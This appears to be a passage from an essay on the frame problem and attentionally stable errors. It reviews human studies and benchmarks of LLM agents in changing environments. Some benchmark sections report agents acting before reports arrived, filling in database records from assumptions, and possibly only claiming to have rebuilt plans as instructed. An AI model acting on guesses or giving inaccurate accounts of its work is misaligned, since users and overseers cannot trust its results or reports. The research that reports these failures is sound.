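The building contains too much for the designer to list or the robot to check. Philosophers call this the *frame problem*, a term John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced in 1969 for a narrower difficulty in logic. A program that reasons about moving a box needs to conclude that the walls stay the same colour, and stating every such non-effect separately would take an enormous number of rules. Logicians have since found workable ways to state these non-effects compactly.

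The wider problem is how an agent can tell what is relevant without first examining everything that might be. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with three imaginary robots, each trying to save its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The first pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. The second works out the consequences of its actions, and runs out of time on irrelevant ones, such as proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still listing the thousands it should ignore.

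The agent cannot use the value of information to make this first selection, because it has to think of a look before it can calculate that look's value. The calculations also add up. If each one reduces the robot's reward by 0.001, evaluating 10,000 possible looks reduces it by 10, as much as the robot earns from a quick delivery.

### Can a program judge what is relevant?

Some cognitive scientists think that no amount of engineering will remove this obstacle. In 2012, John Vervaeke and colleagues developed a theory of *relevance realization*, which holds that people make hard problems manageable by continually adjusting what they attend to as they deal with the world. In 2024, Johannes Jaeger, Vervaeke and others went further and argued that this ability is not a kind of computation. On their account, an algorithm needs a well-defined problem to work on, which in Savage's terms is a small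 world. Living things have to turn an ill-defined situation into such a problem first, and they can do it because they must keep themselves alive, which makes some things matter to them.

The argument is right that the difficulty lies in choosing a small world, and Savage himself couldn't state rules for doing so. But a program may be able to follow rules that nobody can write down. Programs learned to recognise faces from examples, although nobody can write down full rules for that either. Showing that relevance is beyond computation would require something like Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. The argument from the needs of living things isn't such a proof, though it may explain why organisms are good at noticing things that nobody told them to look for.

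In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) instead used the theory as a source of design rules. Their program, R3Con, answers questions about collections of documents too large for a language model to read at once. It summarises what each document contributes to the question, then rereads each document using the summaries of the others. In their example, it has to find everyone Dracula killed in Bram Stoker's novel, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. One cutting reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm. The cutting's relevance becomes clear only in light of the ship's log, in which the captain plans to tie his hands to the wheel. R3Con found all 13 victims, while the nine other systems tested all missed the deaths on the ship. On two benchmarks, it beat the strongest of those systems by about 20 and 8 percentage points.

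So a program can improve its results by revising what it treats as relevant. The frame problem remains, because R3Con starts with a given question and a finite set of documents, and it reads every document twice to sort them. A robot in a corridor has no finite set of things to check and no given question to determine whether the floor is relevant.

### Shortcuts and reserved exploration

A more practical reply to the frame problem is that an agent doesn't have to derive relevance if it has learned good habits. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to select computations*, trained a program to estimate the value of a computation with little computation. It combines a few quantities that are easier to calculate, such as the value of one more step and the value of knowing everything, using weights it learns from practice. On three kinds of problem (when to stop, how to divide effort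 between options, and how to plan), it came close to the best possible performance. In a simulated emergency, it remained useful even after they counted the time it spent choosing computations.

A delivery robot could learn in a similar way to glance at the floor when it sees a mop or a yellow sign. This avoids both the regress and the endless list of irrelevant facts. But the habit depends on the robot's training. If it trained in buildings where cleaners put out signs, it will fail to check the floor in buildings where they don't.

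Designers can also reserve some attention that the model doesn't control. Suppose the robot must use one look per trip to check something picked at random from 20 things its model ignores, including the floor. This is better than nothing, but on the first wet day the robot has only a 1 in 20 chance of looking at the floor, so 19 out of 20 robots would fall before they saw any water. Inspecting the door route before using it works much better. If the robot takes the long route for its first 60 days and examines the door route during that time, it has a 95% chance of seeing a wet floor at least once.

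By the robot's own figures, that inspection loses 1.5 a day, or 90 in all, with no benefit. The robot would never choose to do it, so its designers have to impose it. They can't use the robot's model to set the size of the reserve, but they could base it on how often earlier robots ran into surprises in other buildings. The same reasoning supports sending a supervisor a random sample of the robot's trips, in addition to those on which it asks for help. The supervisor may know what a shiny patch on the floor means, even if the robot has photographed it 60 times and still classifies the pictures as "door open".

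## Experiments on people who overlooked what mattered

Some seaweed farmers in Indonesia, like the robot with its 60 photographs of a wet floor, had plenty of data that they did not use. They had been farming for 18 years on average, and every harvest gave them evidence about a choice that affected their income, but most of them had not learned from it.

### Seaweed farmers who did not know their pod size

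Farmers in the Nusa Penida district cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow seawater, and harvest them 35 to 40 days later. Among many other things, they have to decide how far apart to tie the pods, how far apart to set the lines and how big to cut each pod. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied these farmers in *Learning Through Noticing* because several harvests a year had already given them plenty of chances to learn.

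In 2007 the researchers surveyed 489 farmers, chosen at random from a census of about 2,700, and measured their plots. Nearly all could say how far apart their lines were and what distance they thought was best, but 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess at the best size. Consistent with these answers, pod size varied more across farmers than the distance between pods did, with a standard deviation of 27% of the average compared with 10%.

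The team then ran trials on the plots of 117 of these farmers. In 65 cases, the farmer cut pods as usual, and the team sorted them into small, medium and large and planted each group on separate lines. In the other 52, the team chose the pod weights, using a wider range, and also compared two spacings. Each trial used about 300 pods. The farmers saw or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting.

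In the sorted trials, the median farmer could expect to earn about 7% more by switching from their average pod size to the best of the three size groups, and the best group was worth 23% more than the worst. In the trials with a wider range of weights, the expected gain over the farmer's usual size was 38%. Hanna and colleagues predicted these gains from the trial yields, assuming that seaweed prices would stay the same and that farmers would change nothing else. They did not measure anyone's later income. The best distance between pods was 15 cm for 80% of farmers, and most of them already used it.

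After the trials, a follow-up survey found no significant change in the size of the pods the farmers cut, compared with a control group. The team then gave each farmer a table of results from their own plot, showing the yield for each pod size, and talked it through with them. Two months later, the trial farmers' pods were about 7 g larger relative to the control group's. The original average was 106 g.

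That figure is significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level when the analysis compares each farmer with their own earlier results. There is stronger evidence that the trial farmers responded differently after they saw the tables than before, with a p-value of 0.003 or 0.015 depending on the method. An average in grams may understate the response, because some of the tables recommended smaller pods.

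Hanna and colleagues consider several rival explanations. If the farmers were bad with numbers, they should have got the spacing wrong too. It would be surprising if they could not perceive the differences in size, since the pods on a single farmer's plot typically varied by 39 g. If cutting pods to size were too much work, the tables should not have changed anyone's behaviour.

The trials still have two weaknesses. Every farmer received a table, so the design cannot rule out a delayed reaction to the trial itself. The farmers also knew the team would present the results later, so they had less reason to work out the pattern themselves. The strongest evidence is that farmers did badly on the choice they could not describe and well on one they could, but this compares only two choices.

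### Why experience did not correct the farmers

These farmers knew that pods came in different sizes, so they were not unaware of pod size in the sense used in the theory of unawareness. They apparently did not think size mattered enough to track. Hanna and colleagues model their inattention as a sensible decision based on a mistaken belief.

Suppose tracking pod size for long enough to learn whether it matters takes effort worth 10, and using the right size would bring in an extra 1,000 over the farmer's career. A farmer who thinks there is a 0.5% chance that size matters expects to gain only 5 by tracking it, so doesn't bother. If size does matter, the farmer has given up 1,000 to save 10. Later harvests don't reveal the mistake, because the farmer never connects the yields with the sizes.

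In this model, the loss can be any number of times larger than the effort saved. This is the main difference from rational inattention, in which the agent already knows what is worth watching and so never loses much more than the effort of watching it. Hanna and colleagues compare the farmers to doctors who dismissed hand-washing long after others had suggested that it might prevent deaths in childbirth. The doctors had heard the idea but did not take it seriously enough to look at their own results.

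### Attentionally stable errors

Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, turned this into a general theory. Their agent notices only the data that its own model treats as useful for its decisions. To find out whether it will discover that the model is wrong, they compare two probabilities:

P(the data the agent noticed | its model) ÷ P(the same data | the true model)

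If this ratio falls towards zero as data accumulate, the agent has overwhelming evidence against its model, and they assume that it will give the model up. An error is *attentionally stable* if the agent can ignore everything it considers useless and the ratio does not fall to zero. The false belief then survives because it leads the agent to ignore the data that would refute it.

Their main example is a patient who buys a cold medicine. Suppose a quick recovery is worth 10 to her and the medicine costs 2. The medicine does nothing, and half of all colds clear up quickly with or without it. But the patient is certain that only 20% of untreated colds do. She isn't sure how well the medicine works, so she keeps track of the colds she treats and correctly learns that half of them clear up quickly. By her reckoning the medicine is worth

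10 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 3

which is more than it costs, so she goes on buying it and wastes 2 on every cold.

She could easily find out about untreated colds, for example by watching a friend who never takes anything. If she followed 20 of them and 10 cleared up quickly, that result would be about 87 times as likely under the truth as under her model. With 20 quick recoveries out of 40, the ratio would be about 7,500. But she doesn't count untreated colds because she thinks she already knows how they go, and the treated colds fit her model.

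Her certainty matters. Suppose she thought instead that the figure for untreated colds was either 10% or 40%. Both are wrong, but she now has a reason to count, because the medicine is worth buying only if the figure is below 30%. Her count will come out near 50%, which fits neither. Even if she asks only which of the two is closer, she will settle on 40% and stop buying the medicine. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call it *incidental learning* when data an agent collects for one purpose reveal that something else in its model is wrong.

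The same reasoning explains why people are usually more likely to go on neglecting something relevant than to go on tracking something irrelevant. A patient who wrongly believes that a medicine works better in the morning, but isn't sure by how much, will note when she takes each dose, and her notes will show that the time makes no difference. If the time does matter and she believes that it doesn't, she won't write it down, and nothing in her notes will look wrong. But a patient who is certain how much the morning helps has no reason to keep notes either, and one who is unsure will discover her mistake this way only if some decision depends on the answer. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry is why people's categories tend to be too coarse rather than too fine.

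Larger errors can also last longer than smaller ones. A worker who believes she always files her travel receipts never checks whether she has. A colleague who knows he sometimes forgets, but underestimates how often, puts the receipts on a to-do list and may be shocked to find them still there a year later.

### Fresh eyes

An outsider who knows less about a business may notice what its owner has missed. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues illustrate this with a bagel seller based on a real one whose records the economist Steven Levitt studied. The real seller was good at choosing how many bagels to supply but charged the wrong price for years. Levitt blamed a lack of feedback, but he had found the mistake in records the seller already had.

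Suppose 60 of every 100 customers buy a bagel at $1. The seller knows a competitor is nearby and so believes only 25 would buy at $2. By that estimate, charging $2 would bring in $50, less than the $60 from charging $1, so the seller charges $1 and earns exactly what the seller's model predicts. In fact, 35 customers would buy at $2, bringing in $70. The seller has sales figures from a few weeks when flour was expensive and the bagel price went up, but sees no reason to study them.

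A consultant shares all the seller's beliefs about customers but doesn't know whether there is a competitor. Both believe that 55 customers would buy at $2 if there were no competitor. The consultant checks the sales at $2 to find out whether there is one, and sees 35, which fits neither case. She finds the mistake while trying to learn something the seller already knew.

The consultant needs an open question that leads her to the neglected data, but she does not need to be cleverer than the seller or have the right answer in mind. An outsider who already knew about the competitor and shared all the seller's other beliefs would not have helped.

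### How strong the theory's assumptions are

The agent in this theory assigns the truth a probability of zero. If it assigned any higher probability, it would eventually discover its mistake, because it gives its full attention to anything that might ever prove useful. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues regard these two extreme assumptions as a simplification of a more realistic case, in which attention takes a little effort and the truth seems too unlikely to be worth checking.

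They also assume that the agent can see how every option would have turned out, including those it did not choose, and can look up any past record. The agent has the data available but doesn't look at them, whereas the pessimistic investor in Ba's theory never gets them. Full records can even make an error harder to discover, because an agent that expected to forget might note more as it went along.

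The rule for giving up a model is an extra assumption too. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so the agent must have some other way of recognising that a model it had ruled out fits much better. The theory does not describe how the agent does this or which model it adopts next.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the agent can ignore anything its model treats as irrelevant. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues admit that people who had never heard of nuclear weapons would still notice a mushroom cloud. But psychologists have found that people can miss very conspicuous things while busy with something else.

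In *Gorillas in our midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris asked people to watch a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the game for five seconds. About half the viewers who count passes miss the gorilla, according to Smithsonian magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?*. In an earlier experiment with the umbrella woman, everyone who watched without a task noticed her. Even experts can miss what they aren't looking for. In a 2013 study, many radiologists searching lung scans for cancer missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the nodules they were looking for.

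A newer paper, *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, complicates the usual reading of these results. In the largest set of such experiments so far, people who denied noticing an unexpected object could still, as a group, report its location, colour and shape. Some of them may have seen more than they were willing to say. This may not help a decision-maker much, since information is useful only if it influences the decision.

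*A hypothesis is a liability* describes a version in which students received invented figures for the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people, which formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. Students with no hypothesis to test were almost five times as likely to see the gorilla as students with three, according to *The data-hypothesis conversation*. *The data-hypothesis relationship* objects that finding an irrelevant gorilla is not much like making a scientific discovery. The criticism is fair and applies to the video as well. The seaweed farmers, however, missed something that affected their income. It was also harder to spot, because it was a pattern across many pods and no single pod looked strange.

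### When people did better with less information

In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) tested in a laboratory whether a confident mistake can stop people learning from available evidence. In their problem, 15 of 100 projects are successes, and a test gives the right result 80% of the time. On average, 12 of the 15 successes and 17 of the 85 failures will test positive, so a project that tests positive has a 12 in 29 chance of being a success, or 41%. Many people put this chance at 80% because they ignore how rare successes are, a mistake psychologists call *base-rate neglect*.

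The experimenters told 64 students about the 15 successes and the 80% accuracy, and told another 64 neither figure. Over 200 rounds, every student saw test results and whether each project had succeeded, with a full record on the screen. An ideal agent that knew the figures would answer 41% in the first round and need no feedback. More than half of the informed students began with the answers that base-rate neglect predicts. By the last round, the informed group's average answer was 54% and the uninformed group's was 46%.

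The students who had begun with base-rate neglect accounted for the entire gap. They were able to learn, as the results from another informed group showed. The experimenters told that group after the first round that its answers were wrong, and its final average was 43%.

This result doesn't contradict Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility, because the theorem applies to agents that update by Bayes' rule. The students misused the two figures, and their misplaced confidence made them less responsive to the feedback.

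To measure attention, Esponda and colleagues let further groups lock in their answers at any point, though they could not leave early. Half of the informed students locked in within 20 rounds, compared with 6% of the uninformed. Informed students who had not neglected the base rate also locked in early, so doing so was not always a sign of error.

The experimenters also showed some students a running table of how often projects with each test result had succeeded. With the table, the final averages were 44% for informed students and 41% for uninformed ones. Summarising data that people already had helped, as it did with the seaweed farmers. By comparing the groups with and without tables, Esponda and colleagues estimated that informed students had learned from positive results as if they had taken in only 10% of them, against 18% for the uninformed. These estimates, which assume that students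 with tables took in everything, indicate that overconfidence and inattention both contributed to the gap.

A similar pattern appeared in a voting problem, where one option looked risky but could never turn out worse than the other. In the last round, 75% of people who had started without the numbers chose the risky-looking option, compared with 57% of those who had started with them. When the experimenters described the options in a more complicated way, people who had the numbers were less sure of their first answers, and the gap shrank to three percentage points.

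Starting with less information also had a disadvantage. At the end of the main experiment, both groups received the figures for a new problem, with 95 successes in 100 and a test that was 85% accurate. Of the students who had started without figures, 47% neglected the base rate, compared with 25% of those who had started with them. Apparently, some of the informed students had understood their mistake, whereas the others had learned only the right answer to the old problem.

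### Which findings apply to machines

The argument about attentionally stable errors applies to any learner, human or not, that uses its own model to decide which data to examine, if that model rules out the truth and nothing else checks the data. One example is a delivery robot that stores its door readings and deletes its pictures of the floor. Its readings will keep fitting its model however often the floor is wet, at least until it falls.

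Keeping the pictures would let an engineer do for the robot what the tables did for the farmers. But the tables worked only because the farmers, who were not watching pod size, happened to cut pods of many sizes that could be compared. A machine that cut every pod to exactly 106 g would leave no such variation in its records, so its owner would have to run a new experiment to find out whether size mattered.

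The theory also implies that a second copy of the robot's program would be a poor check on its work, because it would have the same beliefs and the same questions. A person might notice what the robot missed, but people can lose this advantage by relying on the machine. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that if someone can hand every decision to an algorithm that does what their own model recommends, any error in the model can be attentionally stable. In their example, a ride-hailing firm uses a pricing algorithm that assumes demand changes smoothly with price. The firm never learns that many customers treat $14.99 as if it were much cheaper than $15.00. It might have noticed this if its staff had studied the sales figures to set prices themselves.

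The measured effects may not carry over to AI systems, because they come from people. The farmers' neglect of pod size depended on how much effort it takes to keep track by hand and eye, and the students' results depended on how confident they felt and how long they were willing to watch. A language model can read 200 results at once, so it may avoid the students' lapses of attention. But it has also learned from human writing, in which base-rate neglect is common. Experiments on people cannot show which of these influences is stronger.

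## Tests of AI agents in hidden and changing environments

Researchers can test language models directly by having them work as *agents*. Software repeatedly shows the model its situation, carries out the action it chooses, and shows it the result. In a simulated environment, researchers can hide part of it or change it while the agent works, then count how often the agent still succeeds.

### A grid game with hidden rules

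*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines many such difficulties in one text-based game. The player must collect three keys on a square grid and leave through a door, but sees only the 5 × 5 cells around itself. Some cells contain "rule tiles" whose effects the instructions don't explain. Using one gives a key half the time if the player has plenty of energy. If energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes another hazard. The player can spend energy to scan, which widens its view for one step, or to measure, which reveals hidden cells nearby. Moves fail more often when energy is low.

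The game shows up to 20% of the cells in view incorrectly, and up to 10% of moves fail at random. Every 25 steps the "weather" can change, which alters how reliable moves are and how fast energy drains. Every 50 steps the game moves the player to another part of the grid, and after 100 steps the player's actions become less reliable or use more energy. Hazards spread throughout the game.

Each of five models played 50 games on each of three grid sizes, with these success rates:

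| | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The average win rate for the first four models falls from 45% on the smallest grid to 33% and then 31.5% on the larger grids. Not every model follows this pattern, and 50 games are too few to rank them. A model that wins 40% of its games in the long run would score below 34% or above 46% in about a third of 50-game samples.

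These figures also lack a point of comparison, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka don't report how often a perfect player, or a person, would win. Even a perfect player would probably lose some games, since the game places only two keys on the grid and the third has to come from a rule tile or a hidden cell, both of which involve luck.

The four stronger models did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps and then almost stopped, although conditions kept changing. This pattern makes sense in a static world, where a map is most useful before the player plans a route, but a map of a changing world goes out of date. The models had some reason to look again, because they had read in the prompt that the world might change and they received a log of events such as shifts in the environment.

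The agents wouldn't necessarily have done better by scanning more. The player can always see the nearest cells without scanning, and a failed move gives some evidence about the weather. No experiment tested whether agents told to keep scanning would win more often. GPT-5 mini gathered the most information early on and needed the fewest steps when it won, but it didn't win most often.

Many games also ended before much had changed. On the smallest grid, GPT-5 mini's wins took 23 steps on average, and the weather first changes at step 25. Even on the largest grid, the four stronger models each averaged at most 85 steps per win, so many of their wins came before the player's abilities changed at step 100.

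### Which difficulty does the most damage

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also ran games with only one difficulty switched on. Faster-spreading hazards generally lowered success rates, and Gemini 3 Flash did especially badly when they spread fastest. Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did better with a moderate amount of noise, and GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game relocated it every ten steps. Perhaps relocation let it see more of the grid without walking there.

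But each of these results comes from only five games. An agent that wins half its games in the long run has about a 19% chance of winning at most one of five games, and the same chance of winning at least four. Win rates as far apart as 20% and 80% could therefore be due to chance, and the stranger results need to be repeated before anyone bases a theory on them.

The pooled data give somewhat better evidence. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka fitted a statistical model to each agent's full set of games and found that agents tended to lose more often when hazards spread and when the door was farther away. But the models predicted wins and losses correctly only about 60% of the time. In the main games, always predicting a loss would have been right 63% of the time for the four stronger agents.

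Spreading hazards are therefore the most likely cause among the factors tested. The single-factor games covered noise, hidden cells, spreading hazards and relocation. They did not isolate changes in weather or in the player's abilities, so they provide little evidence about whether agents notice that a familiar action now works differently.

### Events that do not wait for the agent

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from Meta in which the clock keeps running while the model generates a response, unlike the grid game, which pauses. The agent works for the owner of a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, messages, a calendar and taxis. Other people send messages and cancel appointments on a schedule that the researchers set, whether or not the agent has finished its current task.

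In one task, the user is viewing a property with a friend and wants the agent to update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. In another, the agent must ask colleagues who is ordering the taxi and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The test has 1,120 such scenarios. People wrote 800 of them, and the other 320 are modified versions with changes such as random tool failures and added spam email.

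A notification setting controls which events the software announces to the agent:

- At *low*, the agent hears only from its user.
- At *medium*, it also hears about new emails and messages, changes that other people make to the calendar, and cancelled orders and rides.
- At *high*, it hears about everything, including new products in the shop and new flats to rent.

The agent can always check an app without being told to, so the setting determines how much it has to decide for itself where to look. Here the researchers choose which events interrupt the agent, whereas Horvitz and colleagues had to work out which messages should interrupt a person. Froger and colleagues used the medium setting for their main comparison, so the scores mostly measure how well agents respond to alerts and are weaker evidence about whether an agent would check the inbox without one.

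GPT-5, with its reasoning set to high, had the best overall score, 42%. It passed 69% of the tasks that mainly required a long series of actions and 40% of those that required adapting to a change. These are different tasks, so the changes alone may not explain the gap. With random tool failures and irrelevant events, the score was 35%.

On the tasks with deadlines, GPT-5 scored 0% at its high reasoning setting, 2% at low and 5% at minimal. More reasoning improved its results on the other tasks that involve change, but here it made the agent late. Froger and colleagues confirmed this by rerunning the deadline tasks without counting the model's response time. GPT-5's score at the high setting rose from 0% to 34%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8% to 27%. So slowness alone accounted for GPT-5's failure on about a third of the tasks, and it failed the rest even when response time didn't count.

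### Results that arrive in the middle of the work

Many AI agents now divide a job among *subagents*, which work in parallel and report back to a main agent. Suppose one subagent reports that a program passes all its tests, and then another tidies up the code. The first report is now out of date, but the main agent receives no message about this and has to work out for itself that the tests need to be run again.

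*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 200 tasks involving late reports. In some, a late report corrects information that the main agent has already used. In others, the late report is out of date, as when an old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement to buy something for $42. A controller holds back each report until the work reaches the intended stage or a time limit runs out.

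Each task has a hidden list of what the agent should change, leave alone, avoid and check again, along with the result it should reach. The *response score* averages the agent's scores for handling the report and for the final result. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept its original goals, but never properly checked the revision. It met two of the three criteria for handling the report and all the criteria for the result, so it scored (2/3 + 1)/2, or 83 out of 100.

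Most runs went much worse. The nine agents' average response scores ranged from 19 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45 for Claude Sonnet 5. For three of the agents, Zeng and colleagues also scored two comparisons. A program written in advance with the right response to each event got 96 to 99, and a continuation that the agent's model produced without seeing the new report got 4 to 16. So the agents did use the reports, but far from fully.

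Average scores were lowest when a report arrived twice (9) and when a subagent failed (12). An agent that ends its run before the report arrives scores zero, so some of the low scores may reflect stopping too soon rather than mishandling a report.

Zeng and colleagues also compared delivering the reports one at a time while the main agent worked with delivering them all together after every subagent had finished. Agents completed 26.0% of tasks with the first method and 29.7% with the second. All nine agents did worse when the reports arrived during the work, by between 1 and 6 percentage points.

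Good's theorem implies that getting the reports earlier should not hurt an ideal agent with time to spare, but the real agents sometimes acted too soon. In one task, they had to recover a database whose latest changes were in an encrypted log. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 both succeeded when the reports came together. When the reports were due one at a time, both opened the database before any had arrived and without decoding the log, then filled in records from assumptions. Both left one value at 100 when it should have been 150. In another task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still had one of the plans it needed, which ended the run and cancelled the subagent.

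These cases don't prove that the timing caused the failures, since the subagents' work also varied between runs. The timing also explains only a small part of the difficulty, because about 70% of attempts failed even when the reports arrived together.

Zeng and colleagues tested one possible remedy by telling three agents to rebuild their remaining plan after every report. The agents' response scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, and they made 7.5% to 10.2% more calls to the model. The experiment didn't check whether the agents followed the instruction, so we can't tell whether rebuilding a plan is ineffective or the agents only said they had done it.

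### Testing whether actions still work

An agent may also be wrong about what its own actions do. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, tested this with a normal and an altered version of each simulated task. In one altered version, a robot arm always stops a fixed distance from where the agent sends it. In another, a mobile robot turns right when told to turn left. Other tasks involve mislabelled tubes of paint, or a store of blocks whose contents the agent doesn't know at the start.

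Fang and Ke compared four existing planning methods with their own, InfoSeeker. All five use a language model and revise their plans after failures. InfoSeeker also instructs the model to try some actions purely to learn what they do, before it plans how to finish the task. With the mobile robot, it first tries the commands for all four directions and notes where each one takes the robot.

With the language model Gemini Flash 2.0, the best existing methods moved the robot arm to its target in nearly every normal trial. In the altered version, none of the four succeeded more than 6% of the time. InfoSeeker succeeded in 80%. The results for all the altered tasks were more mixed:

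| Altered task | Gemini: best existing method | Gemini: InfoSeeker | GPT-4o: best existing method | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm off target | 6% | 80% | 12% | 22% |
| Directions reversed | 18% | 46% | 8% | 44% |
| Paint tubes mislabelled | 6% | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| Paint container dirty | 60% | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Single stack, unknown store | 22% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
| Several stacks, unknown store | 36% | 34% | 50% | 26% |

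InfoSeeker did better than the best existing method in ten of the twelve comparisons. However, its largest gain nearly disappeared with a different language model, and on the task with several stacks it either did no better than the best existing method or did much worse. On the normal versions of the tasks, it was usually close to the best existing method, so the extra checking did little harm when nothing was wrong.

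The existing methods failed even though they had the evidence they needed. One kept commanding the mobile robot to go forward and then right, although the robot went backward and then left each time. This agent observed its commands fail and still kept its assumption about what they did, whereas the seaweed farmers never connected their yields with pod size.

Telling the existing methods about the uncertainty didn't help much either. On the single-stack task, Fang and Ke gave them the same description of it that InfoSeeker had, and the best of them rose from 22% to 28%, far below InfoSeeker's 62%. They improved more with extra time. When trials were limited to one minute instead of 100 steps, the best existing method reached 62% and InfoSeeker 98%, which suggests that ordinary trial and error can also find the answer, but more slowly.

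InfoSeeker has the agent test its actions even when it has no particular reason to doubt them, like the exploration that a designer might reserve for the delivery robot. The results seem to be good evidence that such tests help. How much they would help current systems is much less certain, because the tasks were small and hand-made, and both language models are now old. Newer models may run such tests without being told to, as the four stronger models did at the start of the grid game.

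### Evidence that general models already cope

Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* that general models can already handle events that arrive mid-task and mainly need software that lets them do so. Their system, AsyncLLM, runs several copies of a model at once with shared memory. One copy can monitor a video for important events while another reasons about what has happened and a third writes a description.

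The system used models from the Qwen 3 family that were not trained for any of these tasks. On football videos, it judged when to speak more accurately than Mage-VL, a model trained specifically for streaming video, scoring 55% to 63% against Mage-VL's 53%. In two scenarios from the video game *Doom*, it kept the benefits of reasoning while reacting much faster than an agent that reasoned before every move.

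The most relevant test had 34 tasks in which the agent monitored a computer's logs for problems such as memory leaks. An ordinary agent that read the whole log before answering got 21 right. AsyncLLM, using the same model, got 19 right, but it answered after 55% of the log on average and used less than half the computation. Where an early warning matters, this is worth the slightly lower accuracy.

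However, Yakushev and colleagues got these results only by telling the model to consider just problems with resources such as memory, and to keep its reasoning short. Without that instruction, it spent so long on unrelated issues that it fell behind the log, and its accuracy dropped below 10%. The researchers had decided for the model what was relevant, and an agent given the same instruction would have less reason to report other problems, such as a stranger logging in.

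These findings don't really conflict with the low scores on *Async-RBench*. AsyncLLM shows that a general model can take in new information while it works, without special training. The subagent tasks also require the model to judge which earlier work the new information affects, and the agents did badly at this.

Better software can also help with that judgement. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, let subagents pause and ask the main agent for a different goal, more tools or more time. This raised success rates by an average of 9.1% relative to the strongest alternative, across three sets of tasks including a selection from *Gaia2*. An increase of that size would turn 40% into about 44%.

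Newer models may have improved more than any of these figures suggest. In June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still had GPT-5 in first place and no entries after September 2025, so it can't show whether they have. Scores on a related test, ARC-AGI-3, have risen quickly. It consists of 135 game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to the blog post *gap between human frontier models*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, compared with a human baseline of 100%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the newer model scored 30.2% in July 2026, four months after the test came out. The success rates from the grid game are therefore probably not a lasting limit on language models.

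### Surprises that the designers wrote down

Controlled tests are good at finding causes because researchers can rerun them with one thing changed, which is impossible with a real accident. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting thinking time but kept the tasks otherwise the same, they could see how much of GPT-5's failure was due to slowness. Fang and Ke compared a robot arm that obeyed its commands with one that missed by a fixed distance.

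But in all these tests, the designers thought of every surprise in advance. The agent may not know what a rule tile does, but it knows that rule tiles exist and that their effects are hidden. It has to work out something its model of the game already includes as an unknown, whereas the delivery robot's model doesn't include wet floors at all. The faulty robot arm is closer to the delivery robot's situation, since the existing planning methods were given no indication that a fault might occur, and the fault caused one of the largest falls in performance in any of these tests.

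The designers also decide how often surprises happen. A real building doesn't change its rules every 25 steps, so a 40% success rate in the grid game can't be used to predict how often a delivery robot will fail in a month. That prediction would require knowing how often each kind of surprise occurs in the building, including kinds nobody has thought of.

The scoring has a similar limit. In *Gaia2*, the agent's changes to the apps must match a list that the human annotators wrote. If the agent noticed a real problem that the annotators had overlooked and sent someone a helpful email about it, the email could count as a mistake. Zeng and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their lists may leave out some valid responses.

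Future scores may also become harder to interpret, because developers can train on the tests. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) used 458 of the 800 public *Gaia2* scenarios for training, 153 for validation and 189 for the final test. The three groups involve different phone owners, so a model can't pass by memorising somebody's calendar. But they share the same apps, tools and kinds of task, so a model could learn, for example, that friends often suggest another time after it has booked an appointment. This useful habit would raise its score without showing that it could handle a kind of event missing from its training. A better test would include a kind of surprise that appears in neither the training nor the instructions.

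Some events in these experiments surprised the researchers. Zeng and colleagues had people check the automatic scoring of 405 runs and found that every disagreement came from a failure in the computer systems running the test. They fixed the faults and reran the affected tasks. Froger and colleagues adjusted their simulated clock so that service outages would not count against the models. Both decisions were reasonable, because an agent's score should not depend on whether a server crashed, but they also removed from the results the few events that nobody had planned.

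## Tests of how language models allocate their own reasoning

The agents in those tests worked in worlds that were partly hidden or kept changing. A language model can also spend its effort badly when it has all the relevant information. A *reasoning model* writes out its working before it answers. It writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. More tokens mean more computation, so a researcher can count them to measure roughly how much effort the model spent on each part of a task.

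### An exam with a single budget

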